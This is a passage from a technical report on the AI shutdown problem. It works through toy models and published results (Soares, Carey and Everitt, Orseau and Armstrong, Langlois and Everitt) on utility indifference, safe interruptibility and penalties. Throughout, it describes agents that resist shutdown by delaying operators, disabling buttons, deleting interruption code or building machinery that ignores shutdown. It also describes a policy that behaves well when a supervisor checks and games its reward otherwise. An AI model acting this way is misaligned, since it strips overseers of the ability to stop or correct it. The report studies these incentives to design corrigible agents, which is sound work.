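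| Go straight to the forbidden room and obey the signal | 2 × 3 = 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Go straight to the forbidden room and ignore the signal | 9 × 3 = 27 | −1,000 | −973 |
| Work in the yard for seven steps, move to the forbidden room for the last two, then obey | 7 + 6 = 13 | 0 | 13 |
| Tie the shoelaces, work in the forbidden room for seven steps, then obey | 7 × 3 = 21 | 0 | 21 |

The agent ties the shoelaces, though it would obey any signal that reached it. Raising the penalty to a million changes only the third row, because the winning plan contains no ignored signal. Having the agent assume that a signal will come doesn't help either, because it can still delay the signal and gains 3 points for each step of delay. Fixing the arrival time as well would remove the reason to tie the shoelaces, but the agent would then be planning on an assumption about the button that contradicts its own world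 model.

With these timings, delaying the operator benefits the agent only if it looks at least seven steps ahead. At six steps the last two plans tie at 9 points, and at five the agent does better to leave the operator alone. Stuart Armstrong's block-pushing problem, in *A toy model of the control problem*, has a similar threshold. A robot does best by pushing several blocks into a hole, but it is switched off once a camera detects a block there. In *Toy model of the AI control problem animated version*, a robot that only plans begins to block the camera at a planning depth of 17. A browser demonstration, *DQN agent in toy control problem*, uses an agent that learns by trial and error. *AI Risk Demos* points out that a tree search, which explores sequences of moves inside a model, could find such a plan without having tried it, so people watching the agent beforehand would get no warning.

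### Obeying a signal and leaving it alone

The shoelace agent would pass every test that sent it a shutdown signal and checked that it stopped. Such a test doesn't measure the agent's effect on whether and when the operator can send that signal. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, illustrate the same gap with a chatbot whose goal is to keep a person talking for as long as possible. It could ignore a request to stop by opening a new chat window, or it could steer the conversation so that the person never asks it to stop.

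Carey and Everitt define obedience as

P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1

where H = 0 means that the person requests shutdown and S = 0 means that the agent, along with any agents it has built, shuts down. The notation do(H = 0) means that we set the request from outside, whatever the agent has done to make it more or less likely. So the definition covers requests that the agent would in fact have prevented. They contrast this with a weaker version that looks only at requests that actually occur. An agent that prevented every request would satisfy the weaker version automatically, because it would never have a request to disobey.

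An agent can be obedient even when the person is unable to make the right request. Carey and Everitt therefore add vigilance, which requires the person to request shutdown whenever, given what they know, letting the agent continue would be worse than shutting it down. An agent that ties the operator's shoelaces can still be obedient, but the operator is no longer vigilant. A third condition, caution, covers an agent that makes itself indispensable. If shutting it down would now do great harm, a vigilant person may have no reason to ask, so a cautious agent has to keep the expected result of its own shutdown at or above a neutral score of 0.

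An agent with all three properties has an expected value to the person of at least 0. Whenever continuing would be worse than shutdown, the vigilant person asks for shutdown and the obedient agent stops. In all other cases, continuing is at least as good as shutdown. The person therefore does at least as well as if the agent always shut down, and caution ensures that always shutting down has an expected value of at least 0. The proof fails at its first step for the shoelace agent, because the operator wants to ask for shutdown but can't.

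A penalty for disobedience can even give the agent a reason to interfere with the button. In the running example, suppose the agent could ignore a press and carry on. Without a penalty, it expects 10 points whether or not a press comes, so it has no reason to disable the button, which would lose it 1 point. If ignoring a press carries a 20-point penalty, the agent will obey the press instead. Being off is worth 0, so the expected value of leaving the button alone falls to 8, while disabling it is still worth 9. Any penalty above 5 makes disabling the button the better choice.

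### Adding penalties for interference

The designer could penalise tying shoelaces as well. Soares and colleagues consider a version of this fix that adds a separate penalty for each kind of interference, including deception, and they think it is generally the wrong approach.

Their example is an agent with utility function U whose programmers meant to give it a different one, U\*. If the programmers notice the mistake, they may replace U, which would score badly under U. The agent therefore benefits if they keep believing that U and U\* are the same. A penalty for deception only lowers the utility of some ways of getting this benefit, so the agent has a reason to look for ways of influencing the programmers' beliefs that its utility function doesn't count as deception. One might be to show them a selection of true but reassuring results.

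The shoelace program has the same structure. With tying shoelaces penalised, the best remaining plan that leaves the operator free is worth 13. If nobody had thought to penalise locking the lounge door, that plan could take two steps longer than tying shoelaces and still be worth 5 × 3 = 15. If the door is penalised too, the agent looks for a third method.

Soares and colleagues add that the search is objectionable even if it is sure to fail, because the programmers have written a program that looks for ways to get past them, which they would not want. They compare penalties to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to counteract the heating coil. They would prefer a design in which the incentive never arises. Arbital's *Omnipotence test for AI safety* generalises the point into a test of whether an AI would cause bad outcomes if it suddenly knew everything and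 could bring about any result it chose. An agent fails this test if it leaves its operator alone only because it hasn't yet found an unpenalised way to interfere.

I'd expect most designers to agree with the diagnosis and still want some penalties.

 

The argument is weakest against penalties for disobedience itself. Soares and colleagues use one in their own model. Their shutdown function U_S in effect penalises carrying on after a press, because it scores carrying on lower than shutting down. Carey and Everitt prove that a large enough penalty for failing to shut down can produce an agent with all three of their properties, provided the agent also plans as though it had no influence over the request. The proof assumes that an obedient course of action exists, and that an agent planning in this way will keep the person vigilant and remain cautious. The penalty then has to secure only obedience,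 which it did well in Pakkanen's first program.

A penalty can also discourage interference without listing the methods an agent might use. *Attainable utility preservation*, or AUP, penalises an agent for changing how well it could pursue a range of other goals, compared with doing nothing. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) tested it in small grid worlds, one of which contained an off-switch that the agent could disable. An agent without the penalty disabled the switch, while the AUP agent left it alone, although nothing in the penalty referred to switches. Avoiding shutdown increases what an agent can achieve, and AUP penalises increases as well as decreases, so a variant that penalised only decreases failed the test. Two other variants left the switch alone only when the penalty had a higher weight.

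Tying the operator's shoelaces would probably incur such a penalty too, since it gives the agent much more time to work. But many harmless actions that make an agent more capable would also incur it, and the designer still has to choose a weight large enough that the penalty exceeds whatever the agent might gain.

Vagueness can help in a similar way. Suppose a trained classifier labels which actions count as interference, and the agent can't be sure how it will label a new one. Delaying the operator gains 8 points over the best plan that leaves the operator free. With a penalty of 1,000, a 1% chance that the classifier flags the delay lowers the agent's expected score by 10 points, so the delay is no longer worthwhile. The agent would also give up any useful action that gained 8 points and carried the same risk, and it would still benefit from finding a way to delay the operator that the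 classifier was almost certain to miss.

Armstrong has looked for a way to make such loopholes harder to use. *Forum digest corrigibility utility indifference and related control ideas* (2015) summarises the idea that a plan that follows only the letter of a restriction reveals more about small changes to that restriction than a plan that follows its spirit. A designer might be able to use this difference to make plans that follow only the letter less likely.

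Carey and Everitt propose replacing the penalties with hard constraints. The agent picks the highest-scoring course of action from those that are obedient, cautious and certain to keep the person vigilant. No number of points in the forbidden room could then justify a tied shoelace. But vigilance and caution are both defined by what is good for the person, so applying the constraints exactly would require knowing the person's true utility function. A designer who knew it could tell the agent to maximise it, and would have much less need for a shutdown button.

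## How the agent predicts its own later choices

The planners described so far have mostly tried to forecast their own last action, A₂, correctly. If a press would make them shut down, they expect to shut down. A designer can give a planner a different forecast, and this can change what it does with the button. Two agents with the same world model, utility function and button can differ only in how they predict their own later behaviour, yet one will disable the button while the other leaves it alone.

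### Scoring the future with the present reward function

Both agents use a design that came from work on a different problem. An agent that can change its own program may find it easier to change its utility function than to score well on the one it has. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of an agent that plays chess through a text interface. A bug lets the agent submit a command in place of a move, including one that replaces its utility function with a function that always returns the top score of 1. An agent that wants high scores from whatever utility function it will have later submits that command, and then has no reason to keep playing chess.

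The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber met this problem in 2007 while designing Gödel machines, agents that can rewrite any part of their own code. Schmidhuber's solution was for the agent to simulate the future and score it with the reward function it has now. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, call this current-RF optimisation, where RF stands for reward function. Everitt had earlier called it simulation optimisation. Write Sₜ for the state of the world at step t and Θₜ for the reward function the agent has at that step. At step k, the two kinds of agent maximise the expected values of different sums over later steps t:

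Ordinary agent: Σ R(Sₜ; Θₜ)

Current-RF agent: Σ R(Sₜ; Θₖ)

The current-RF agent's sum doesn't include the later reward function, so a chess agent of this kind keeps playing chess. Sotala's simulated agent left its prediction engine alone for the same reason.

Later reward functions can still matter to a current-RF agent because they will guide its later actions, which affect the states Sₜ. The formula does not specify how the agent should predict those actions.

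### Two forecasts of later actions

Everitt and colleagues distinguish two kinds of agent by whether they account for time inconsistency (TI), which here means pursuing one goal and later undoing the work because the goal has changed. A TI-considering agent predicts that its later actions will follow whatever reward function it has by then. It works backwards from the last step, working out what it would choose under each reward function it might have. A TI-ignoring agent simulates its later actions as if its present reward function will determine them all, even if that function changes.

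They show the difference in a gridworld, a small board on which the agent moves one square at a time. The agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its user wants diamonds, but the reward function mistakenly gives +1 per step for each rock in the goal area and −1 for each diamond. If the agent walks over the user's square, the user corrects both numbers. The agent can also flip the sign of either number by standing on a particular square.

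An ordinary agent sets both numbers to +1 and collects everything. For the two current-RF agents, suppose an episode lasts ten steps and the direct route passes the user. With the direct route, the agent has one object in the goal area for the last six steps. A detour around the user leaves time for only four. (These timings are for illustration.)

- The TI-considering agent predicts that if it passes the user, it will want diamonds afterwards and will push one into the goal area. Its present function scores that at 6 × −1 = −6. The detour lets it go on wanting rocks and scores 4, so it avoids the user.
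- The TI-ignoring agent predicts that it will push a rock into the goal area whichever way it goes. The direct route scores 6 and the detour 4, so it walks past the user. The user corrects its reward function, and it then collects a diamond.

The TI-ignoring agent does what its user wanted, though its reward function doesn't favour correction. It accepts correction because its simulation leaves out the correction's effect.

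The same thing happens in the running example. Suppose a button press replaces the agent's reward function with one that favours shutting down, and the agent then shuts itself down.

| Agent | Leave the button alone | Disable it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI-considering | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8 | 10 − 1 = 9 | Disable |
| TI-ignoring | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 10 = 10 | 10 − 1 = 9 | Leave alone |

The TI-ignoring agent wrongly predicts 10. It will shut down in a fifth of cases, so it will average 8 by its original reward function. But this error makes its choice very stable. The agent compares V with V − c, and neither the probability of a press nor the value of being off affects the comparison. It therefore leaves the button alone even if a press is almost certain, provided that disabling the button would lose it some reward. It also gains nothing by causing a press, so it meets the third of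 the five requirements as well as the second.

The agent also doesn't guard its reward function against accidents. If the shortest route to the goal area crossed one of the squares that flip a number, the agent would still take it. Everitt and colleagues therefore recommend a TI-considering agent for a designer who mostly fears accidental damage to the reward function, and a TI-ignoring agent for one who mostly wants to be able to change it. A designer who is installing a shutdown button presumably cares more about being able to change it.

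### Three assumptions

These results need assumptions about how the reward function is connected to the rest of the world. Under all three assumptions below, the only reason a TI-considering agent can have for influencing its later reward function is to preserve it. Under the first and third, a TI-ignoring agent has no reason to influence it at all.

1. The reward function is private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. This fails if others can read it. An agent might then change its reward function to convince them that it will cooperate. An operator who inspected reward functions and restricted any agent with a worrying one would create a similar incentive, even for a TI-ignoring agent.
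2. The reward function carries no information about what will happen next. This fails if the user's reaction to a change reveals something useful. A TI-considering agent might then alter its reward function just to see what the user does. A TI-ignoring agent has no such reason if it also assumes that it won't observe its later reward functions.
3. The reward depends on the state of the world and not on which reward function the agent has at the time. This fails if a designer tries to encourage correction by awarding points for each one. The agent would then want corrections it doesn't need, and might make mistakes on purpose to get them.

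Everitt and colleagues accept that real systems may not fully satisfy these assumptions. I think the first assumption is the most likely to fail in the case of shutdown, since operators deciding whether to press a button will want to know what the agent is trying to do.

### Hedonistic, ignorant and realistic agents

Everitt and colleagues draw the same distinction in their 2016 paper on self-modification but reach the opposite conclusion. They compare three agents that can rewrite either their utility function or their policy, the rule that picks an action in each situation.

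| Agent | Scores the future with | Predicts later actions from | Attitude to rewriting itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Its later utility function | Its present policy | Seeks it |
| Ignorant | Its present utility function | Its present policy | Indifferent |
| Realistic | Its present utility function | Its later policy | Avoids harmful changes |

The hedonistic agent does what the chess agent did with the bug. If utility lies between 0 and 1 at each step and the agent multiplies it by γ for each step of delay, no course of action can total more than 1/(1 − γ). An agent that gives itself a function that always returns 1 reaches that total, so this is its best plan. Whether it then resists shutdown depends on details that the paper leaves open. If the new function also returns 1 while the agent is off, V equals W in the general condition, and the agent has no reason to touch its button.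 If the score stops at shutdown, V is much larger than W, and the agent might care only about surviving to collect more of its guaranteed score.

The ignorant agent predicts its later actions from its current policy, even when a plan would replace that policy. It therefore assigns the plan the same value whatever new policy it installs, and may damage itself by accident. The realistic agent foresees the damage. Everitt and colleagues prove that if its first policy is optimal, every later policy it adopts will also choose optimally by its first utility function, at least in the situations it reaches. Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had established only that one optimal policy leaves itself unmodified. The later theorem covers all optimal policies, including those that break ties arbitrarily.

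"Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents" (2016) concludes that the ability to self-modify is harmless only if the agent foresees the consequences and judges them by its present utility function. The paper calls such an agent realistic, and it is the same as the TI-considering agent. The paper's ignorant agent makes the same forecast as the TI-ignoring one. The paper measures performance by the agent's first utility function, assuming that this function captures what people want, so an agent that protects the function is acting as people want. The paper acknowledges that if the function is wrong, the agent resists correction. The agent may also rewrite itself to stop learning, if learning would change its goals, or to stop exploring, since exploration usually lowers the score it expects.

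### Learning from interrupted experience

The TI-ignoring forecast grew out of work on reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions lead to rewards. An agent that learns from its interruptions may come to avoid them without simulating a shutdown.

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors for a reward of 0.6 or fetch boxes from outside for a reward of 1. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it in. If we count one box per trip, a trip outside earns 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors. The designers set the rewards correctly, but their interventions changed the task and led the robot to learn behavior they didn't want.

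Orseau and Armstrong's remedy is to treat an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's behaviour instead of an event in its surroundings. When an operator interrupts, a fixed policy such as "stop moving" takes over. The combined policy is

INT(π)(a | s) = θ · I(s) · π_INT(a | s) + (1 − θ · I(s)) · π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the agent's own policy picks action a in state s, π_INT is the policy that takes over, I(s) is how strongly state s calls for an interruption, and θ is an upper limit on the chance that the interruption takes effect. θ has to start below 1 because an agent that was always stopped at the edge of an area would never learn what lay beyond it. An agent is safely interruptible if θ can rise towards 1 while the agent still learns to act as well as if nobody would ever interrupt it again.

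In their worked example, an agent has two states and halves the value of rewards for each step of delay. Action a always pays 1, but taking it in the first state leads to the second, where an operator may interrupt and force a move that pays nothing. Action b pays 0.9 and keeps the agent in the first state. Without interruptions, always taking a is worth 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2 and always taking b is worth 0.9/(1 − 0.5) = 1.8. If the operator interrupts at least half the time, a is worth no more than

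1 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.25/(1 − 0.5) = 1.75

An agent that takes interruptions into account will therefore choose b and never enter the state where the operator can interrupt it.

Whether a learning agent does this depends on one term in its update rule. Many such agents store a number Q(s, a), their estimate of the total reward that follows from taking action a in state s. After each step they move the estimate some way towards a target:

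- Q-learning: r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)
- Sarsa: r + γ · Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action that actually comes next

Here r is the reward just received and s′ is the new state. Q-learning uses the best action available in the new state, even if an operator is about to prevent it. In the example it learns that a is worth 2. Sarsa uses the next action that occurs, including a forced one, so interruptions lower its estimates of the actions that lead to them. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and Sarsa is not. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible with a small change to its update, which after an interruption uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the forced one.

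Orseau and Armstrong also prove a weaker, long-run-average version of the result for an idealised agent that can learn to act well in any deterministic environment a computer could simulate. Like the agents in this report, it plans with a model of its surroundings. But no computer could run it, and the guarantee allows interruptions to take effect only with probability 1 − 1/log(t + 1) at step t. With natural logarithms, about 7% of attempted interruptions would still fail after a million steps. They leave open whether the probability can rise faster.

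### The off-switch gridworld

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes a test of this problem. An agent crosses a small warehouse to reach a goal worth 50 points and loses 1 point per step. The shorter route passes through a square where, half the time, an interruption holds the agent in place until the episode ends at 100 steps. The longer route crosses a button that disables the interruption.

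According to *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which reuses the test, the direct route takes 8 steps and scores 42 if nothing interrupts the agent, while the route over the button takes 12 steps and scores 38. An interrupted agent scores −100. These numbers meet the general condition, since V is 42, W is −100, p is 0.5 and c is 4, which makes p(V − W) 71, far more than c. The expected reward is 38 for pressing the button and −29 for the direct route. Leike and colleagues instead judge the agent by its score in episodes without an interruption, where the direct route is better, at 42 to 38.

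Two learning programs were trained for a million steps each, with 20 random starting points, and the worst quarter of the runs was discarded. A2C, which learns from the results of its current behaviour, learned to press the button. Rainbow, a descendant of Q-learning, ignored the interruptions, as Orseau and Armstrong's theory predicts.

Rainbow's result depended on which action it recorded during an interruption. The agent might propose moving left while the environment executed "up". The researchers had to change their program so that Rainbow learned from the executed action, "up". It could then continue to treat moving left as leading to the goal. If it had recorded "left", it would have learned that moving left from that square often does not lead toward the goal, which would have given it a reason to use the button.

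Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave a text version of the test to four language models released in 2025. The models saw the grid and the available moves, but no description of the rewards, and played 100 episodes of up to 50 steps. Qwen3-235B-Thinking averaged 41.27 on the safety score, which is close to the maximum. But its reasoning showed that it mistook the interruption square, marked "I", for an object to collect. It walked onto the square, stopped moving, and concluded that it had picked the object up. GPT-4.1-mini averaged −45.92, but a score near −50 mostly means that a model didn't reach the goal. Neither score is good evidence of the model's disposition towards shutdown.

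### Which objectives give a reason to avoid interruption

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, found that Leike and colleagues had misidentified why their programs behaved differently. Leike and colleagues had attributed the difference to whether a program learns about the policy it is following, as Sarsa does, or about the best policy, as Q-learning does. Langlois and Everitt add to the standard model of reinforcement learning a function P_A(a | π, s), which gives the probability that the environment executes action a in state s when the agent's policy is π. This function can represent an operator who takes over, a safety filter, or damage to the agent's motors. They then ask which policy satisfies each of four common learning objectives.

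- Reward maximisation: choose the π that maximises E[Σ γᵗ Rₜ | π]
- Bellman optimality: Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · E[max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)]
- Virtual policy value: Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · E[Q(s′, a′)], with a′ drawn from π
- Empirical policy value: Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · E[Q(s′, a′)], with a′ drawn from P_A

E is the expected value. Under the last three objectives, the agent takes the action with the highest Q in each state. The four objectives lead to different behaviour only when someone changes the agent's actions.

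An agent can respond to overrides in two ways. It can steer towards situations where overrides are less likely, for example by disabling an off switch in advance. It can also shape its policy to avoid triggering them, for example by behaving well wherever an overseer checks. The table lists the responses each objective can encourage, with the scores for the running example if a press overrides the agent's actions.

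| Objective | Steers away from overrides | Shapes its policy to avoid them | Leave alone / disable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward maximisation | Yes | Yes | 8 / 9 |
| Bellman optimality | No | No | 10 / 9 |
| Virtual policy value | No | No | 10 / 9 |
| Empirical policy value | Yes | No | 8 / 9 |

The second and third objectives don't contain P_A, so an agent that satisfies either of them behaves as though its chosen actions always took effect. This is another form of the TI-ignoring forecast. Virtual policy value is a counterexample to the earlier explanation because it concerns the policy the agent is following but still ignores overrides. Empirical policy value uses the real next action but assumes no interference with the present one. Sometimes no policy satisfies this objective. Langlois and Everitt construct a case where one action looks best only until the agent is certain to choose it,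 when the environment replaces it with a worse one.

A game with a supervisor tests the analysis. An agent chooses whether to do a task in reality or in simulation, and gets the opposite of its choice 10% of the time. In reality, completing the task gives a reward of 2 and exploiting a flaw in the reward gives 3. In simulation, the same actions give 0 and 1. Whenever the agent enters reality, the supervisor first runs its policy in simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor forces the real agent to abort, which gives a reward of −3.

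Langlois and Everitt trained each of four algorithms 100 times, for 10 million steps per run, and each algorithm reached its same policy in every run. The expected rewards below follow from the rules of the game.

| Algorithm | Objective | Learned behaviour | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Bellman optimality | Chooses reality, exploits in both | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Virtual policy value | Chooses reality, exploits in both | −2.6 |
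| Empirical Sarsa | Empirical policy value | Chooses simulation, exploits in both | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Reward maximisation | Chooses reality, exploits only there | 2.7 |

An honest agent that chose reality and completed the task would average 1.8. Evolution strategies, which try out many policies and favour those that earn the most, did better by finding a policy that behaves well when the supervisor simulates it and exploits the flaw afterwards. Langlois and Everitt argue that the two lowest-scoring agents are the most desirable, because the supervisor catches them every time and the flaw in the reward becomes obvious. I agree, but this result is uncomfortable for a developer because the agents that are easiest to oversee earn the least.

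On a slightly altered off-switch gridworld, Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the switch alone, while Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies disabled it. Virtual Sarsa was less stable than the others, and some of its runs alternated between the two behaviours during training.

### When shutdown is an event in the world

A companion test from Leike and colleagues shows the weakness of ignoring overrides. An agent walks towards gold worth 50 points and can drink some whisky on the way for 5 more. The whisky makes 90% of its later actions random, so it takes much longer to reach the gold. In Langlois and Everitt's smaller version, the two algorithms that left the off switch alone drank the whisky, and the two that disabled the switch avoided it. An agent that assumes its chosen actions always take effect expects the extra 5 points but not the delay.

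A designer can get both cases right by choosing, for each kind of interference, whether the agent learns from the action it proposed or the action that was executed. Learning from the executed action hides the interference by treating it as a change to the agent's actions, while learning from the proposed action reveals it as an event in the world. But this works only if the designer controls how the agent learns about interruptions.

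The main limit of this approach for a planner is that the agent ignores a shutdown only if the shutdown works by changing the agent's choices. Suppose that pressing the button in the running example instead cuts the power to a robot's motors. The robot is TI-ignoring, so it simulates itself as still trying to finish the task after a press, but its world model predicts that motors without power don't turn. The task therefore goes unfinished in a fifth of its simulations, leaving the button alone scores 8, and the robot disables the button. It does this even though its goal and its forecast of its own choices haven't changed.

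A learning program in a gridworld gets information about interruptions only from its own records, which the designer can edit. A planner with a broad world model may already model how power switches work before anyone has pressed its button. *Interruptibility* (Yudkowsky, 2017) makes the closely related objection that safe interruptibility changes only what an agent learns after an actual interruption, so it doesn't help with an agent that predicts its first one. Orseau and Armstrong offer their idealised planner as a counterexample to the fear that very capable agents must resist shutdown. The counterexample is sound, but only because they define an interruption as a change to the agent's policy, and the agent's models of the environment leave out that change. It doesn't apply to a planner that models its own hardware.

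The same difficulty arises when several agents learn together. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) proposes a separate definition of safe interruptibility for this case. When an operator interrupts one agent by overriding its actions, neighbouring agents see a change in their surroundings and can learn from it.

*Enter the Matrix* (Riedl and Harrison, 2017) proposes hiding the interruption more thoroughly. When interrupted, the agent keeps receiving rewards in a virtual world and believes it is still acting in the real one. This could work for an agent that learns from the rewards it receives. But a planner that scores real outcomes and foresees the switch to the virtual world would predict that its real task will go undone, so it would have the usual reason to prevent the switch. A designer could instead make the planner assume that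 pressing the button will never have any effect, but that is an assumption about the button rather than about the agent's own choices.

### No reason to keep the button working

Even when a shutdown works by overriding the agent's actions, an agent that ignores it will not prepare for it. A TI-ignoring robot carrying a heavy load has no reason to put the load down first, even if it predicts that the button will be pressed. Orseau and Armstrong raise this problem for scheduled interruptions, such as an hour of maintenance every night at 2 a.m. People would want the agent to accept the interruption and to leave its work in a safe state beforehand. Orseau and Armstrong suspect that this may need a completely different solution.

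The agent also has no reason to preserve the mechanism that interrupts it, as Yudkowsky argues of any sufficiently advanced AI that knows about its interruptibility code. Even a small gain would lead the agent to delete the code. In the running example, suppose that deleting it frees some memory and adds 0.5 to the value of the finished task. The TI-ignoring agent scores keeping the code at 10 and deleting it at 10.5, so it deletes the code. Nobody can shut the agent down after that, even though avoiding shutdown played no part in its calculation.

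The agent would treat any machine it builds the same way. If leaving out a shutdown button makes the machine slightly cheaper to build, the agent leaves it out and so fails the fourth of the five requirements.

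## What score the agent gives to being switched off

So far the running example has scored being off at 0. Let that score be s instead, and let the agent also have the option of pressing the button itself, at a cost of 1. It now has three choices:

- Leave the button alone: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × s = 8 + 0.2s
- Disable the button: 10 − 1 = 9
- Press the button: s − 1

The agent disables the button if s is below 5 and presses it if s is above 11.25. Anywhere in between, it leaves the button alone. With s at 8, for example, leaving it alone scores 9.6, disabling it scores 9 and pressing it scores 7.

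In general, if running is worth V, a press has probability p and either kind of tampering costs c, the agent has no reason to tamper as long as

V − c/p ≤ s ≤ V + c/(1 − p)

This range shrinks as tampering gets easier. If c falls to 0.1, s has to be between 9.5 and 10.125, and if c falls to 0, s has to be exactly 10. More capable agents usually find easier ways to tamper, so a score that works for a weak agent may fail for a stronger one.

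Soares and colleagues prove that both limits exist for a wide class of actions. Their first theorem gave the threshold of 5 earlier. Their second theorem is its mirror image: if shutdown scores high enough, the agent will accept a setback to its task to make a press more likely. (Their model counts the cost of an action only when the button stays unpressed, so with a press that is sure to work, their upper limit would be 10 rather than 11.25.)

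The obvious remedy is to set s, the score for being off, equal to what the agent could achieve by running, and to update it as that amount changes. Here the amount starts at 10. If s stays at 10 and tampering lowers the score by 1, the agent leaves the button alone only while running is worth between 8.75 and 15. If the agent finds a better method and running becomes worth 20, disabling the button scores 19 and leaving it alone scores 18. If a breakdown reduces the value of running to 2, pressing the button scores 9 and leaving it alone scores 3.6.

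### Utility indifference

Stuart Armstrong's *Utility indifference* (2010) is motivated by a scenario in which a person has a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of defection. An AI that knows about the detonator has a reason to take control of it, or of the person. Armstrong proposed a way to make the AI indifferent to the explosion.

Soares and colleagues adapt the idea to their three-step model. They start with the normal utility function U_N and the shutdown function U_S, and add a correction f to the second:

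U = U_N if nobody presses the button

U = U_S + f(a₁) if somebody does

f(a₁) = E[U_N | no press; a₁] − E[U_S | press; a₁]

The first part of f adds the score the agent would expect from its normal goals if the button stayed unpressed. The second part subtracts the score it expects from U_S after a press. For each first action, the agent therefore expects the same total score whether or not the button is pressed.

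In the running example, suppose U_S is 1 if the agent shuts down after a press and 0 if it carries on. We must also assume that disabling the button and pressing it each fail sometimes, because otherwise one of the two expectations would be undefined.

| First action | Expected U_N if unpressed | f | Score if pressed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 10 | 9 | 1 + 9 = 10 | 10 |
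| Disable it | 9 | 8 | 1 + 8 = 9 | 9 |
| Press it | 9 | 8 | 1 + 8 = 9 | 9 |

The agent's expected score no longer depends on the probability of a press, so the agent gains nothing by changing that probability. If the value of running rises to 20, f rises by 10 and the agent still doesn't interfere with the button.

To calculate f, the designer has to know what the agent will do after a press, and can work this out from U_S alone, so the definition isn't circular. The agent chooses using U, which contains f, but f depends only on the first action. After a press, it therefore adds the same amount to every final action and can't change which one is best. The agent compares 1 + 9 for shutting down with 0 + 9 for carrying on, and would make the same choice by comparing 1 with 0.

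Soares and colleagues prove that after someone presses the button, this agent does whatever U_S ranks highest, so it shuts down. Before that, it ranks its actions only by the U_N it expects if nobody presses the button, so it acts as if it were certain that nobody will. It won't accept any loss, however small, to make a press more or less likely.

The TI-ignoring agent got the same scores from a wrong forecast. The indifferent agent predicts its shutdown correctly, and the correction makes up for the loss. It therefore leaves the button alone even when a press cuts the power to its motors, the case in which the TI-ignoring robot failed.

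*Indifference and compensatory rewards* describes both methods as payments. Suppose a designer wants to move an agent from reward function R₀ and policy π₀ to reward function R₁ and policy π₁. According to *Indifference and compensatory rewards*, the agent has no reason to resist or cause the change if it receives

V(R₀ | π₀) − V(R₁ | π₁)

where V is the agent's own estimate of its future reward. An interruption changes the policy but not the reward function. Q-learning, whose estimates ignore which policy it is following, gives both policies the same value, so the payment is zero. That explains why Q-learning is safely interruptible without any correction.

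The compensating reward can also keep an agent from preparing for its next goal at the expense of its present one. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, describe a robot at a concert that hands out wristbands to people old enough to drink, and later serves drinks. Humans check 1% of visitors, and the robot loses a point for each mistake they find. At the bar it gains a point for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband. Half the visitors are under age, and judging by looks gives the right answer two times out of three. Giving wristbands only to people who look old enough earns about 0.50 points a visitor, while giving them to everybody earns 0.99, so the robot gives them to everybody. If it receives a reward between the two jobs that cancels whatever it stands to gain at the bar, it goes by people's looks when handing out wristbands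 and still serves anyone with a wristband afterwards.

### Nothing to spend on obedient successors

An indifferent agent won't accept a lower score to ensure the machines it builds can be shut down. Consider again the agent that writes software for heavy machinery. Suppose making the machinery respond to the button lowers the agent's score by 0.1, and U_S gives 1 if everything stops after a press but −1,000 if the machinery keeps going.

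| Machinery | Expected U_N if unpressed | Expected U_S if pressed | f | Score if pressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys the button | 9.9 | 1 | 8.9 | 9.9 |
| Ignores the button | 10 | −1,000 | 1,010 | 10 |

The agent builds machinery that doesn't respond to the shutdown button. A harsher penalty doesn't help, because f compensates the agent for all of it. Soares and colleagues prove that this happens however little the agent saves by building such machinery and however large the penalty is. They think the problem will be hard to fix, because the method works by compensating the agent for what it loses in a shutdown.

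The correction is also fragile, because, as Armstrong and O'Rourke point out, an agent would neither gain nor lose expected reward by deleting it. They suggest making the subtracted term slightly smaller, so that the agent would lose some expected reward by deleting the correction. This would probably leave the rest of its behaviour the same.

It also matters when the shutdown score is calculated. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines a cruder version in which the agent's score for shutting down is whatever score it expects once it has reached the place where someone could press the button. If the task scores 10 from there but 10.5 by a route that avoids the place, the agent takes the route that avoids it. The paper suggests giving the agent the score it would have expected if it had avoided shutdown.

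### Managing the news

The correction also gives the agent a strange reason to press its own button. In an example from Soares and colleagues, somebody tosses a coin, and U_N is 10 on heads and 0 on tails. The agent can either watch or build a small mechanical arm that presses the shutdown button if the coin lands tails.

- Watch: if the button stays unpressed, heads and tails are equally likely, so the score is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5.
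- Build the arm: if the button stays unpressed, the coin must have landed heads, so the score is 1 × 10 = 10.

The agent builds the arm. The coin still lands tails half the time, but when it does, the arm presses the button and the correction gives the agent a score of 10, which is what it would expect if the button had stayed unpressed. Soares and colleagues call this managing the news. The agent arranges for bad news to arrive only together with a press, so the bad news doesn't lower its score.

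The good outcome can be as unlikely as you like. If one lottery ticket in a million wins 1,000, an agent that arranges for its off switch to be pressed whenever its ticket loses will score the plan at 1,000.

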